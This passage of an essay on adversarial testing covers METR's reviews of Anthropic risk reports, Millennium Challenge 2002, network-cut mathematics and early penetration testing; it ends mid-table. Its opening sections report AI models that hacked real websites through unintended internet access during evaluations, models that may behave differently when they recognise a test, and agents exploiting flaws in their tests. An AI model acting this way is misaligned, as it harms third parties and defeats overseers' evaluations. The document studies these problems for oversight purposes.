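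METR had less access a few weeks earlier, when it reviewed the same report's misalignment section in October. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. Deeper access gave METR better evidence in November, but it also gave Anthropic more to remove. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic describes this trade-off as deliberate, saying that it lets evaluators see the material and share their evidence and conclusions because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety.

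### What a reviewer can find by reading

Reviewers can find problems in a safety argument without testing the model. METR (2026) reviewed the R&D section of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating R&D. Part of the evidence was a survey about how staff used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk. The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

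METR nevertheless agreed with the report's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. It could tell from reading the report that the argument did not support the conclusion, but it needed evidence about the model to judge whether the conclusion was true.

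With the underlying data, a reviewer can also test how much a result depends on its assumptions, without running any AI models. METR's companion study estimated that scores on an index of AI capabilities had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. By Brinsa's account, changing an assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks was distributed produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

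Reading a safety case cannot reveal events that its author doesn't know about. Mowshowitz gives the example of Anthropic, whose models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. A careful reader of an earlier safety case could have asked whether the test environments were sealed, but someone would have had to inspect the environments or the transcripts to find out.

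Covert capabilities are harder still to check, because inspecting the records may not be enough. Anthropic's evidence that its models lack them comes largely from evaluations, and a model that recognised an evaluation could behave differently during it. A reader can point out this undercutting defeater without any access. Finding out whether it applies to a particular model requires experiments on that model, which may be inconclusive if the model recognises them too.

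Some arguments are too vague for a reviewer to attack. The breaker in ARC's game can win because the builder has committed to a definite strategy and a definite claim about it. Ajeya Cotra, who helped write ARC's report and now works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies' public claims about losing control of AI, by contrast, are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses about what could go wrong, gather evidence on them and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge the reasoning.

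## Millennium Challenge 2002: an opponent free to choose its moves

Millennium Challenge 2002 was a US military exercise that ran from 24 July to 15 August, cost $250 million and involved about 13,500 service members. The military promised that a separate opposing side would be free to choose its own moves. That side crippled the US fleet in its first major attack, and the organisers then took over more and more of its decisions.

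The opposing force's commander, the retired Marine lieutenant general Paul Van Riper, gave his account in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), dated 12 August. According to the National Security Archive (2024), the Pentagon took eleven years to answer a request for the document and then declassified only part of it.

Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, describes Van Riper as a prominent sceptic of the ideas under test who set out to win outright and expose their weaknesses, so he was not a neutral witness. The organisers gave their side in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), a press briefing transcript. General Buck Kernan headed US Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, and Major General Dean Cash directed its work on new concepts.

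### The concept under test

U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* explains that the exercise was meant to assess a concept called "rapid decisive operations". Cash traced it to a request from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to resolve in weeks the kind of conflict that took months.

The concept relied heavily on prediction. "Operational net assessment" combined intelligence from separate agencies and treated the enemy as a connected system, so that a staff could foresee the effects of each of its own actions. "Effects-based operations" used those forecasts to choose between military, diplomatic, economic and other kinds of pressure. Together they supported the claim that a US force with better information would defeat a regional enemy quickly, whatever the enemy did. Testing that claim required an enemy who could do something unexpected.

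The scenario was set in 2007, in a country on the Persian Gulf where a rogue commander had taken control of the south. According to Zenko, Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led the US side, "Blue", with 350 people, and Van Riper played the rogue commander, leading "Red" with 90. They fought mostly in 42 linked computer simulations, while live troops carried out parts of the operation at nine sites.

Van Riper had reason to want a promise of free play. In an exercise the year before, Zenko reports, the controllers (the staff who run a game and decide its results) told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried ballistic missiles. Blue's commander had never known where they were, but the controllers assumed that future sensors would find them.

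### Couriers, signal lights and a first strike

The organisers limited Red to equipment that such a country could plausibly have in 2007. Red still had ballistic and cruise missiles, aircraft, mines, mini-submarines, small boats and chemical weapons, and it could call on terrorist groups and pirates. Van Riper planned to keep Blue out of the region, to use weapons and methods that Blue could not match in kind, and to hide how far the national government supported him. His computer had no link to Blue's data, so he followed events through a simulated news network and briefings from his own commanders.

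Van Riper expected Blue to intercept or destroy his electronic communications, so he sent his most sensitive messages by courier, and control towers used flashing lights instead of radio to signal pilots preparing to take off. He told subordinates what he wanted done and left the method to them, which he called being "in command and out of control".

The controllers who modelled Blue's attacks on this network assumed that Red would switch to cell phones and satellite links, which Blue could intercept, once certain parts were destroyed. Blue also destroyed all three commercial radio and television stations in the south because it feared they were carrying coded orders. Red could still communicate, since the couriers could get through. The database behind Blue's operational net assessment described Red's methods, but Blue kept relying on its usual technical countermeasures.

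By the morning of 27 July, Van Riper believed Blue was about to attack. Blue had issued an ultimatum that expired that day, rejected two attempts to open talks, and was moving a second group of amphibious ships into the Gulf. The US government had recently announced a policy of pre-emption, and he decided to strike first. Red had rehearsed the day before with about two-thirds of the aircraft, keeping them over land, and noticed no reaction from Blue.

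Zenko describes a barrage of missiles from ground launchers, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats packed with explosives made suicide attacks. The missiles quickly overwhelmed Aegis, the radar system meant to track and intercept them. Van Riper recalled that it was over within ten minutes.

### What the constraints left untested

The first constraint, in force from the start, was that Red could not begin any significant offensive action between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. and could only respond to Blue. The controllers said this was because Blue had too few people to operate its simulated units around the clock. Zenko reports that neither side could start an attack at night, but Van Riper reproduces a 29 July message that barred Red's ground forces from starting combat and allowed Blue's to do so. Because Red was restrained for half of every day, the exercise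 could not test whether Blue could maintain its pace and its picture of the enemy against an opponent who might attack at any hour.

The controllers had also barred Red from acting before the exercise officially began. Blue's forces deployed during a 17-day gap between a preparatory event and the start. Red wanted to use those days to lay mines and to fire missiles at US ships from unidentified merchant vessels. The controllers refused because Blue could not adjust its orders during the gap. A carrier group, amphibious ships and advance parties of soldiers and airmen were therefore already in the Gulf on the first day. This meant nobody could test the claim that Blue could get them there against opposition.

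Red later asked to have terrorists shoot down a civilian airliner carrying Blue's troops or supplies. The controllers refused this too, because the computer that processed Blue's deployment was short of memory and could not stop or change its run. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2003), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, had seen only short presentations of the results and could not tell how far the exercise had included threats to Blue's access.

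The ban on early attacks may have helped Red in one respect, because Blue's ships reached the Gulf intact and Red could hit many of them there at once.

After the strike, the controllers set Blue's ship losses so that it kept the minimum it needed to continue. This made it impossible to test whether Blue could still win after a successful first strike against it. Van Riper says the controllers kept adjusting losses throughout the exercise, including those of air and land forces.

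Adjudication, the ruling on what each move achieves, can restrict an opponent as much as a ban can. Red's terrorist groups carried out nine successful attacks inside Blue's area of operations, but most of their actions had no measurable effect on Blue because the controllers did not work out their consequences. Rulings could also favor Blue. Its ships fired 117 missiles of types that the exercise allowed to intercept ballistic missiles, which by Van Riper's count was 67 more than the Navy would have owned even if the first batch had arrived a year early.

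The most serious constraint began on 29 July, when the exercise director started sending operational instructions to Van Riper's chief of staff instead of Van Riper. According to Zenko, Van Riper then stepped down as commander and stayed on as an adviser. One set of instructions required Red's air-defence radars to transmit so that Blue could find and destroy them. The controllers would switch off any radars that survived. Zenko adds that the controllers prohibited Red from firing on the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops.

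The scripting increased in August. When Blue's planners could not assemble enough force to take four disputed islands, the controllers had Red surrender two of them. Blue also wanted to target the Red commander himself but could not find him in the simulation, so the controllers supplied his location every day from 5 August until his scheduled death on 9 August.

Red was now closer to a fixed plan than to an agent, so the exercise could no longer test the central claim that Blue's predictions and speed would defeat a thinking enemy. Van Riper rated the effect on the assessment "very significant", his highest grade, and doubted that any scripted event could count as evidence for the concept.

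Bell cited a special forces raid as evidence that operational net assessment worked, because the assessment had identified a small target whose loss would do great damage to the enemy. Van Riper disputed this, saying that the information came directly from special operations staff among the controllers and that someone connected it to the database only afterwards.

### The request to use chemical weapons

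On 29 July, Van Riper said he would use sarin, a nerve agent, if Blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director refused to allow it, saying it did not fit the character written for the rogue commander. Van Riper disagreed because the character description he was using clearly allowed it. Red asked again on 1 August, and the controllers refused, this time because Blue's response would have involved information classified above the level of the exercise.

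The third reason Kernan gave reporters was that the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, so the live troops could not wait for contaminated ground to clear or look for somewhere else to land.

All three reasons may have been sincere, but only the first concerns what a real enemy would do. The other two explain why the organisers could not include the attack in the exercise, but do not show what it would have done to Blue.

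### How many ships Blue lost

Zenko puts the number of ships sunk at 19, including the carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. The controllers ruled that Blue had lost four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. A retired naval officer examined the missile hits on Red's behalf and concluded that the losses included major warships and four amphibious ships. The officer had spent 30 years in surface ships and had run a unit that taught damage control.

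Some of the disagreement may come from what people count. The officer's list separates destroyed ships from disabled ones, and the controllers recorded several of the disabled ships as fully operational. Even the organisers did not treat the controllers' total as final. When a reporter put it to Kernan that the Blue fleet had been sunk, he answered, "True, it was."

Errors in the simulation also inflated the losses. A fault nobody had noticed beforehand kept Blue's ships from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When the officer removed every hit by such a missile, only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, came off the list of losses.

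Kernan described two other problems that this correction did not cover. The live ships had to stay in approved training lanes near the coast, and the software moved their simulated counterparts to match. Blue's fleet therefore appeared just offshore, although the Navy would normally have kept it over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defence systems, which had been firing on commercial traffic.

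Because of these problems, the count is weak evidence of how many ships a real attack would sink. The surprise is stronger evidence against the concept, because it did not depend on how the software scored a hit. Cash said that operational net assessment had obviously failed, and that the controllers, who could see both sides, knew this before Red struck. Bell sensed that an attack was coming, but his staff had no idea. An intelligence summary dated 15 July had noted that Red's air training was consistent with a near-simultaneous missile attack on an important US ship.

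### The organisers' defence

Kernan argued that Van Riper had treated an experiment as if it were an exercise. The organisers had about 17 days to examine 11 major concepts, and the armed forces needed many of the aircraft and ships for operations elsewhere. Troops were already waiting in North Carolina and California for the landings. Stopping the game when the fleet was lost would have left most of the work undone. "You can't leave this open-ended," Kernan told reporters, and he regretted having used the phrase "free play".

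Cash distinguished between a red team and an opposing force. In his view, a red team's job is to attack a concept from the day someone starts writing it and make it fail. The commander of an opposing force is part of the conditions the organisers set for the other side, and so is never entirely free. Cash thought Van Riper had confused the two roles.

The distinction is reasonable, and the defence works for some of what the exercise examined. The Defense Science Board task force thought one of the strongest results was how quickly a small group of specialists had turned an Army headquarters into one that could command all the services. It was also impressed by the tools that let commanders share information. Neither result depended much on whether Red could choose its moves. The task force was less persuaded about the two concepts that did depend on Red's freedom. It doubted that the exercise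 had taught much that was new about how to carry out effects-based operations, and it had trouble understanding what operational net assessment was.

The defence fails if the organisers offer Blue's victory as evidence. Kernan insisted in September 2002 that the organisers had not preconceived anything, but Joint Forces Command later acknowledged in its report, which Zenko quotes, that Red's free play was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted" and that this ensured Blue's victory.

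The scripting also weakens the case against the concept. Van Riper pointed out that Blue was neither rapid nor decisive, because it took 23 days to assemble its forces and begin its offensive, and Red still held the southern mainland at the end. But the controllers had protected Blue's deployment and then shaped much of the fighting, so Blue's slow and incomplete victory is weak evidence of how the concept would perform without their intervention.

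Kernan suggested separating the simulation from the live exercise in future. Organisers can easily stop a simulation, go back and run it again, which they cannot do with live troops. If they had separated the two in 2002, Red could have kept its freedom in the simulation while the troops practised their landings on schedule, but the link between the commanders' decisions and the forces in the field would have been less realistic.

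### Schelling's argument for live opponents

In a 1987 essay quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a game can produce insights that analysis cannot, because no one, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". He called this an impossibility theorem. Games also motivate people and let players try out policies they would not want to propose seriously, but Schelling did not think these benefits were enough to make his case, because a good analyst could in principle reach the same results without a game.

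Another player has a different list, and also reacts to what the first player does, which they may understand differently from how it was intended. Van Riper took Blue's ultimatum as notice of when the attack would begin. Someone drafting an ultimatum can easily think of the deadline only as pressure on the enemy, and forget that the enemy also learns from it how long they have to strike first.

Sullivan (2024), in *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*, describes a 1982 exercise that simulated a Soviet nuclear attack. The organisers ran it once with a stand-in for the president and once with Ronald Reagan. The plans for keeping the government running assumed that the president would board an aircraft to safety, but Reagan refused because he wanted to manage the crisis from the White House.

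Millennium Challenge is a less clear example. Blue's files described Red's couriers and its training for a missile attack, so somebody on Blue's side had thought of both possibilities. The game was valuable because it showed that Blue had not acted on what it knew, but a careful reader of the files might have discovered this without a game.

Schelling's theorem applies to the opponent as well. Suppose that 100 different enemy moves would defeat a plan, and the planners have thought of 60. If a Red commander has an even chance of thinking of each of the other 40, about 20 will remain. A second commander, equally inventive and independent of the first, would leave about 10. These figures are optimistic, because commanders who trained at the same schools tend to miss the same moves, and each game reveals only the moves that Red decides to play. In practice nobody knows the total, so nobody can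 work out how many moves remain.

Playing more games helps protect against failures of imagination. Sullivan, who took part in twelve war games in five years, nine as Red commander, recommends repetition for this reason. The Defense Science Board task force similarly favoured smaller and more frequent experiments. But a Red commander who plays repeatedly brings the same habits to each game.

An inventive opponent may also find flaws in the game instead of the plan, as AI agents sometimes find flaws in their tests. Kernan complained that Van Riper knew exactly when Blue would have to do certain things, because the live aircraft had to fly on schedule. A real enemy would have no such schedule to exploit, so beating Blue that way would reveal little about the concept.

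Controllers therefore have to rule out some moves, and a Red that behaves nothing like the real enemy can waste everyone's time. They can make these rulings more credible by writing them down before play, with evidence about the enemy's weapons and aims. Kernan told Van Riper during the exercise that he was playing out of character, and Sullivan says Blue players still dismiss Red's moves as things that "would never happen". If controllers exclude a move because it surprised them, they limit Red to what they had already imagined and lose the advantage Schelling saw in having an opponent.

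## Cutting supply routes: how many paths must be blocked

When Blue attacked Red's communications in Millennium Challenge, Red could still send messages by courier. An attacker with a complete map of an opponent's routes can calculate the smallest set of links that must be cut to block them all. Mathematicians at the research organisation RAND worked on this problem because of a study of how to bomb the Soviet railways.

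### The Soviet rail network

The study was *Fundamentals of a Method for Evaluating Rail Net Capacities* (Harris and Ross, 1955), which RAND prepared for the US Air Force. Ross was a retired general who had run the US Army's Transportation Corps in Europe. He and Harris wanted to give commanders quick estimates of how different plans of attack would affect rail traffic from the western Soviet Union into Eastern Europe. The report stayed classified until 1999, when the Pentagon released it at the request of the mathematician Alexander Schrijver, who discusses it in *On the history of the transportation and maximum flow problems*.

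Specialists at the time usually picked out a set of main lines that ran across a network and treated each as independent. Harris and Ross objected that even if an attacker cut all of these, traffic could still get through on other lines.

They drew the network as points joined by links. Each point was a railway division, the district whose staff dispatched the trains, because a map of every junction would have been too detailed. Each link stood for all the track between two neighbouring divisions. In one example, four lines that could carry 24, 8, 2 and 10 trains a day became a single link with a capacity of 44.

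Schrijver counted 44 divisions and 105 links on the finished map. At most 163,000 tons a day could reach the chosen destinations in Eastern Europe, because that was the combined capacity of a line of links across the map labelled "the bottleneck". This traffic used only about 58% of the capacity in western Russia, so bombing a link there might have made no difference.

Harris and Ross used a method called flooding, which an assistant could do by hand. The assistant sends as many trains as possible out of the origins, pushes them forward from division to division, and sends back any that pile up where more trains arrive than can leave. In one example with some divisions out of action, the origins sent out 128,000 tons and the assistant had to send back 25,000. The remaining 103,000 tons completely filled four links whose removal would have cut the origins off from the destinations, which showed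 that no other traffic pattern could deliver more.

Flooding does not always find the maximum. In December 1955, Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson, also at RAND, published a method that always does. They described the problem as finding the largest flow, but Schrijver points out that Harris and Ross were interested in the smallest cut.

### Two theorems about cuts

The simplest case is a network in which each link is either open or closed. Call the starting point s and the destination t. Menger's theorem, named after the mathematician Karl Menger, who published it in 1927, says that the smallest number of links whose removal separates s from t equals the largest number of paths from s to t that have no link in common. Menger's original version removes points instead of links. If C is any set of links that separates s from t, and P is any set of paths from s to t that share no link, then

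min |C| = max |P|.

If five paths share no link, each needs its own block, so four blocks cannot close them all. Less obviously, if five is the largest number of such paths, five well-chosen blocks will close every path in the network, including those that share links.

The max-flow min-cut theorem extends this to links of different sizes. Each link e has a capacity c(e), and a flow sends some amount along each link without exceeding its capacity. At every point except s and t, as much must leave as arrives. To make a cut, divide the points into a group S that contains s and a group T that contains t. The capacity of the cut is the sum of c(e) over all the links that lead from S to T. The theorem says that

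maximum flow from s to t = minimum capacity of any cut (S, T).

Everything that travels from s to t has to cross from S to T, so no flow can be larger than the capacity of any cut. The maximum flow equals the capacity of some cut. To find that cut, take a maximum flow and let S contain s and every point to which more could still be sent, either through spare capacity or by redirecting existing traffic. S cannot contain t, because then the flow could be larger. Every link out of S must be full, and nothing can be flowing back into S, so the flow equals the capacity of this cut. Menger's theorem is the case in which every link has a capacity of one.

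The theorem also makes an answer easy to check. A flow of 163,000 tons proves that at least that much can get through, and a cut with the same capacity proves that no more can.

### Three routes and a bridge

Suppose a depot supplies an army by three routes. The hill road and the valley road cross the same bridge to reach the front, and the coast road goes to the front directly. The hill road can carry 40 tons a day, the valley road 50, the bridge 60 and the coast road 30.

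Cutting all three routes takes only two blocks, one on the bridge and one on the coast road, though a planner who counts routes will expect to need three. The hill and valley routes share the bridge, so at most two routes can be chosen that have no link in common, and by Menger's theorem two blocks are enough. The largest flow is 90 tons a day, with 40 on the hill road, 20 on the valley road and 30 on the coast road, which equals the capacity of the cut.

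The cut with the smallest capacity may not be the easiest to make. Suppose it takes 100 bombing sorties to destroy the bridge and 20 to close each road:

| Links closed | Number of links | Capacity (tons a day) | Sorties needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge and coast road | 2 | 90 | 120 |
| Hill, valley and coast roads | 3 | 120 | 60 |

To find the easiest cut, the planner can run the same calculation with the effort needed to close each link in place of its capacity. The Soviet bottleneck, for example, was where the network could carry least, but another set of links might have been easier to bomb.

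Trying every cut would take too long on a large map. With one origin, one destination and 42 other points, there are 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, ways to divide the points into two groups. Ford and Fulkerson's method finds a path with room for more traffic, fills it, and repeats until no such path remains, undoing earlier choices where necessary. If it always picks the path with the fewest links, it needs at most 44 × 105 = 4,620 rounds on a map the size of the Soviet one. A computer can do this in well under a second, which is one reason penetration testers draw similar maps, called attack graphs, of the ways into a computer network.

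The calculation is this quick only if the map is complete and the planner can close each link separately, with a set amount of effort for each. If bombing one power station would stop trains on several electric lines, the planner has to compare combinations of targets, and no known method solves every such problem quickly.

### Operation Strangle

Eleven years before the RAND study, the Allied air forces tried to cut off two German armies in Italy, where the ground war had stalled south of Rome. In Operation Strangle, from 19 March to 11 May 1944, Allied aircraft attacked railways, roads and ports to leave the Germans with too few supplies to keep fighting in central Italy. According to *Aerial Interdiction* (Mark, 1994), the Allied commander in the Mediterranean hoped that the air attacks alone would force the Germans back to a line between Pisa and Rimini.

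Allied planners disagreed about whether to bomb rail centres or bridges. The British scientist Solly Zuckerman recommended rail centres, where tracks, locomotives and repair shops were close together. Other planners replied that German-held Italy had too many such centres. The US official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, counts 48 major rail yards and more than 100 smaller ones. Every important line also crossed bridges, and destroying a bridge had taken an average of 196 tons of bombs, compared with 428 to block a yard. The orders for Strangle put yards first, but the bombers soon concentrated on bridges.

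The planners wanted to cut every rail line at the same time, 100 miles or more from the front, because they believed the Germans had too few trucks to cover the gap. By 24 March the bombers had cut every through line. According to figures Mark takes from German records, about 30% of the railway carloads for one of the two armies reached the right station between 2 February and 25 March. Over the next month only 7% did, and the rest had to be unloaded farther north. The total number of carloads fell much less, from about 34 a day to 23.

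The Germans first used trucks to carry supplies around the breaks from one train to another, and later used them in place of trains over long distances. They requisitioned several thousand Italian vehicles and moved some supplies along the coast at night in shallow landing craft. They also brought in railway engineers from France, who concentrated on a few lines and could open them for several hours or nights at a time. Allied aircraft attacked the trucks and landing craft too, destroying an estimated 800 vehicles and keeping deliveries by sea below 700 tons a day, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*.

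The Germans did not withdraw. *Operation STRANGLE (Italy, Spring 1944)*, a RAND study (Sallagar, 1972), concluded that the campaign affected their supplies less than the Allies had expected. Part of the evidence was that the two German armies' combined ammunition stocks rose during the campaign, from 32,743 to 37,456 tonnes.

Mark disputes this reading. Heavy fighting in February and March had run the stocks down, so they could rise and still be too low. German planners wanted an army facing a major offensive to hold about three standard issues of ammunition, and one of the two armies never had more than one and a half. Its fuel also fell, from 3,129 to 1,809 tonnes. These figures are good evidence that Strangle left the Germans worse prepared, but they do not show that it achieved its stated aim. With the front quiet, the Germans used so little that their ammunition stocks grew despite the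 reduced supply.

The campaign achieved more once the front began to move. Sallagar found that it paralysed the Germans' ability to shift their forces during the Allied offensive that began on 11 May. An army can stockpile ammunition before a battle, but it has to move reserves during the fighting. Units from the north travelled long distances by truck, by horse-drawn cart or on foot, and arrived scattered and with heavy losses. Oxen towed some tanks because there was no petrol. The Allies entered Rome on 4 June. It is hard to say how much of this was due to Strangle, because the bombers kept attacking the same railways during the offensive while two Allied armies attacked on the ground.

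### Repairs and changing capacities

In the mathematical model, one break closes a line permanently, so a second break on the same line adds nothing. In Italy a second break was useful because engineers had to repair both before a train could pass. By the end of Operation Strangle, aircraft were making an average of 75 cuts a day in an area with about a dozen first-class lines.

A railway line that opens only briefly can still carry a lot. Allied intelligence thought the Germans sent about 15 trains of military supplies to the front each day. A US Army manual cited by Harris and Ross gives a double-track line a capacity of 30 trains a day in each direction. At that rate, three such lines open for four hours a night could carry all 15, provided the trains had somewhere to wait during the day.

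Albert Kesselring, the German commander, said after the war that the Allies might have come closer to stopping all traffic if they had concentrated on certain key points. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* calls this "highly debatable". Kesselring would be right about a network that nobody repairs or defends, where only the links in the cut matter. But the Germans could also have concentrated on those points, and in late April they were already moving anti-aircraft guns from cities and factories to protect the bridges on their main supply routes.

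A planner also needs to know how much traffic the opponent can do without. Early Allied estimates put German military supplies at 5% of the Italian railways' capacity. If that was correct, destroying 90% of the capacity would have left the Germans with twice what they needed. The planners were also unsure how much the Germans needed. Mark reports an estimate of 5,000 tons a day for 14 German divisions in December 1943 and another of 3,250 tons for the same number a month later. Deliveries of 4,000 tons a day would be too little by the first estimate and more than enough by the second.

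Even the capacity of an undamaged link can change when traffic moves to it. Harris and Ross describe two towns joined by a direct line that carries 30 trains a day and a roundabout one that carries 10. If an attacker cuts the direct line, they suggest that the roundabout one might carry 15 to 18 trains a day, rather than the 10 a planner would expect, because the stations at both ends could already handle 40.

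### A link that nobody drew

The planner can allow for repairs and wrong capacities by attacking more often or assuming a larger margin. Neither helps if the map is missing a link. Harris and Ross left Black Sea shipping out of their worked example, so closing the four full links would have stopped the trains but not the ships.

Suppose the river in the three-route example also has an unmapped ford that can carry 10 tons a day from the valley road to the front. If the planner destroys the bridge and closes the coast road, based on the calculation, 10 tons a day will still arrive. The planner could not have learned this from the calculation, which correctly found the smallest cut in a network that left out the ford.

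The map omitted a ford, so the claim that closing two links would stop everything was false from the start. The depot could still send at least 90 tons a day before the attack, because the roads that carried them were real. An incomplete map can therefore show that supplies can get through, but not that closing particular links would stop them.

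## Penetration testers look for a way into a computer network

Penetration testers, whom an organisation authorises to attack its own computers, usually have to find the routes into a network themselves, whereas RAND's analysts had a map of the Soviet railways before they looked for the smallest cut. In the early 1970s, penetration testers worked in "tiger teams" and mainly read a system's code by hand to look for weaknesses. *Security Test and Evaluation Tools* (Hollingworth, Glaseman and Hopwood, 1974), a RAND paper, called such techniques "quite primitive", but they were good enough for the systems of the time. A 1976 report from the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, treated it as common knowledge that an experienced programmer with enough time and a detailed understanding of a system could break the security of most operating systems.

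### The Multics evaluation

Managers whose systems failed a test seldom let the testers publish the details. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974), a report by two US Air Force officers, is an exception. Multics was an operating system that let many people share one computer, and its designers had made security a goal from the start. The Air Force wanted to use it in the Pentagon for people with different security clearances. Karger and Schell later wrote in *Thirty Years Later* (2002), a reprint of the report with a commentary, that the manufacturer, Honeywell, had declined to work on improving Multics because it considered the system secure enough. The Air Force ordered the test to get evidence that the system was not secure enough.

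Karger and Schell expected to find weaknesses in the hardware, software and operating procedures, and aimed for one in each. They guessed at a weakness, confirmed that it existed, practised using it on an Air Force machine, and then used it on the Multics system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) while trying to avoid detection. One attempt crashed the system because they had relied on an out-of-date program listing, but the maintenance staff blamed a disk error.

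To test the hardware, they wrote a program that ran one of 22 tests every minute. Over 1,100 hours it made about 69,000 attempts, and no component failed. But while experimenting with the program, they noticed that under certain conditions the processor skipped its check on whether a user had permission to read or change data. Honeywell told them informally that the error came from a modification to the MIT machine, which engineers had then copied to every other site.

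Finding the weaknesses and working out how to exploit them took about 257 hours and $1,560 of computer time, not counting the hardware test program or unscrambling the system's stored passwords. Identifying the weaknesses took 73 of those hours, 60 of them on the hardware flaw, and making the weaknesses convenient to exploit took 146. Karger and Schell thought a recent computer science graduate with nine months of Multics programming experience could have done the same.

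They also put a harmless change into the Multics software to test whether a real trap door (a hidden way in) could reach customers through Honeywell. Honeywell sent the change out, and a copy reached the Pentagon. Nobody noticed it until about a year after the report came out, although the report had hinted at it.

### The flaw hypothesis method

The flaw hypothesis method is also based on guessing at a weakness and then checking for it. The System Development Corporation developed the method while testing its clients' computers. In *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, Weissman (1995) calls the method his own and dates it to 1973. Linde described it in a 1975 paper.

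The testers first study the system's design, code and operating procedures until they understand how its protections work. They then meet to suggest possible flaws and write each one on a separate sheet. Good sources of ideas include flaws in similar systems, unclear parts of the design, and places where two components meet and nobody was responsible for the connection. Weissman says simple coding mistakes are a poor source because they occur in no logical pattern.

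Next, the testers rank the proposed flaws by how likely each is to exist, how much damage it could do and how much work it would take to check. They do most of the checking by reading the code and documents, and run a live test when that would be quicker. When they confirm a flaw, they ask what caused it and whether the same cause has produced others. Finally, they recommend repairs, or other precautions for flaws that are impractical to repair.

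A graduate class at the University of Michigan used the method on the university's own operating system, which had about 25,000 user accounts. In *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues describe a flaw in some system routines that let information supplied by a user change after the routines had checked it but before they used it. Once the students understood this, they found essentially the same flaw in several other routines, which would have stayed vulnerable if only the first had been repaired.

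The students also saved work by asking what each part of the system depended on. They found that anyone who could alter one protected area of memory could take over everything else. An intruder could interfere with the complicated input and output code only after getting past that protection, so the students concentrated on the protection and didn't study the code intensively.

According to Weissman, four people testing a weakly protected system for six months typically list about 1,000 possible flaws, check the 400 with the highest priority and confirm between 50 and 100. They never check the other 600. If one in 50 of those is real, the team has missed 12 flaws that were already on its list.

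Ranking flaws one at a time can also hide a dangerous combination. In one test that Weissman describes, three flaws that were harmless separately gave the testers complete control when combined. A team that ranks flaws by the damage each would do alone would put all three near the bottom. It can't check every combination either, because 600 unchecked flaws make about 36 million groups of three.

### Repairing only what the testers found

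Karger and Schell argued in 1974 that patching flaws, including those found by a penetration test, could not make an insecure operating system secure. While they were testing Multics, MIT independently repaired one of the flaws they were studying, in how the system checked users' requests. The repair stopped one kind of misleading request but did not solve the general problem of checking requests.

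Weissman calls "hack and patch" a losing method because an attacker needs only one flaw, while the vendor has to fix them all. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and its owner repairs the ten that testers found. An attacker who finds one of the original 100 at random still has a 90% chance of finding one that works. The repairs help more if attackers look in the same places as the testers, because they would probably have found those ten flaws first.

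This is a reasonable defence of patching, and Weissman himself notes that products improve step by step. Finding the cause of a flaw, as the Michigan students did, makes each repair more useful. But a repair can introduce new flaws, so Weissman recommends that the testers repeat the whole test afterwards.

Karger and Schell wanted to go further and rebuild Multics around a security core small enough to prove correct. The Air Force started this work but stopped it in 1976. Meanwhile, Honeywell issued a press release saying that the Air Force had found some problems, that they were all fixed, and that the Air Force now "certified" Multics as secure. Karger and Schell say this was false. In their own report, they had written that other flaws undoubtedly remained and had listed major parts of the system they had not examined.

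### Attack graphs

Testers draw an attack graph because a list of flaws does not show how an intruder could combine them to cross a network. Each point in the graph is a state of the network, such as "the intruder can use the web server as an ordinary user". Each arrow is an atomic attack, a single step that is possible in one state and leads to another. A complete attack is a path from the starting state to one in which the intruder has reached the goal.

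Red teams used to draw these graphs by hand, which is impractical beyond about a hundred points. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (2002), Jha, Sheyner and Wing had a computer build them using model checking, a technique that examines every state a system can reach. They gave the computer a description of the network and a safety claim, such as "the intruder never gains full control of the database machine", and it produced every path that would make the claim false.

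Their first example had two machines, a firewall and four kinds of atomic attack. The intruder could succeed without one kind, but only by setting off an alarm. Removing any of the other three would have made the database machine safe. Adding two machines, four more attacks and some further details produced a graph with 5,948 points and 68,364 arrows.

The graph is exhaustive only for the network and the atomic attacks that somebody entered into the computer. If a machine has an undiscovered flaw, the graph leaves out every path that uses it.

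### Fixes that close several routes

With a complete attack graph, a defender can look for the smallest set of measures that closes every path. This is harder than finding the smallest cut in a mapped railway, which is quick, because one measure can remove many arrows from the graph. Updating a piece of software, for example, may close a step on 50 machines.

Suppose an intruder can reach a payroll database by three routes, and each route depends on two weaknesses:

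| Route | Weaknesses it needs |
|---|---|
| Through the sales office | Reused passwords and outdated software |
| Through the warehouse | Outdated software and machines that trust one another |
| Through a supplier | Machines that trust one another and reused passwords |

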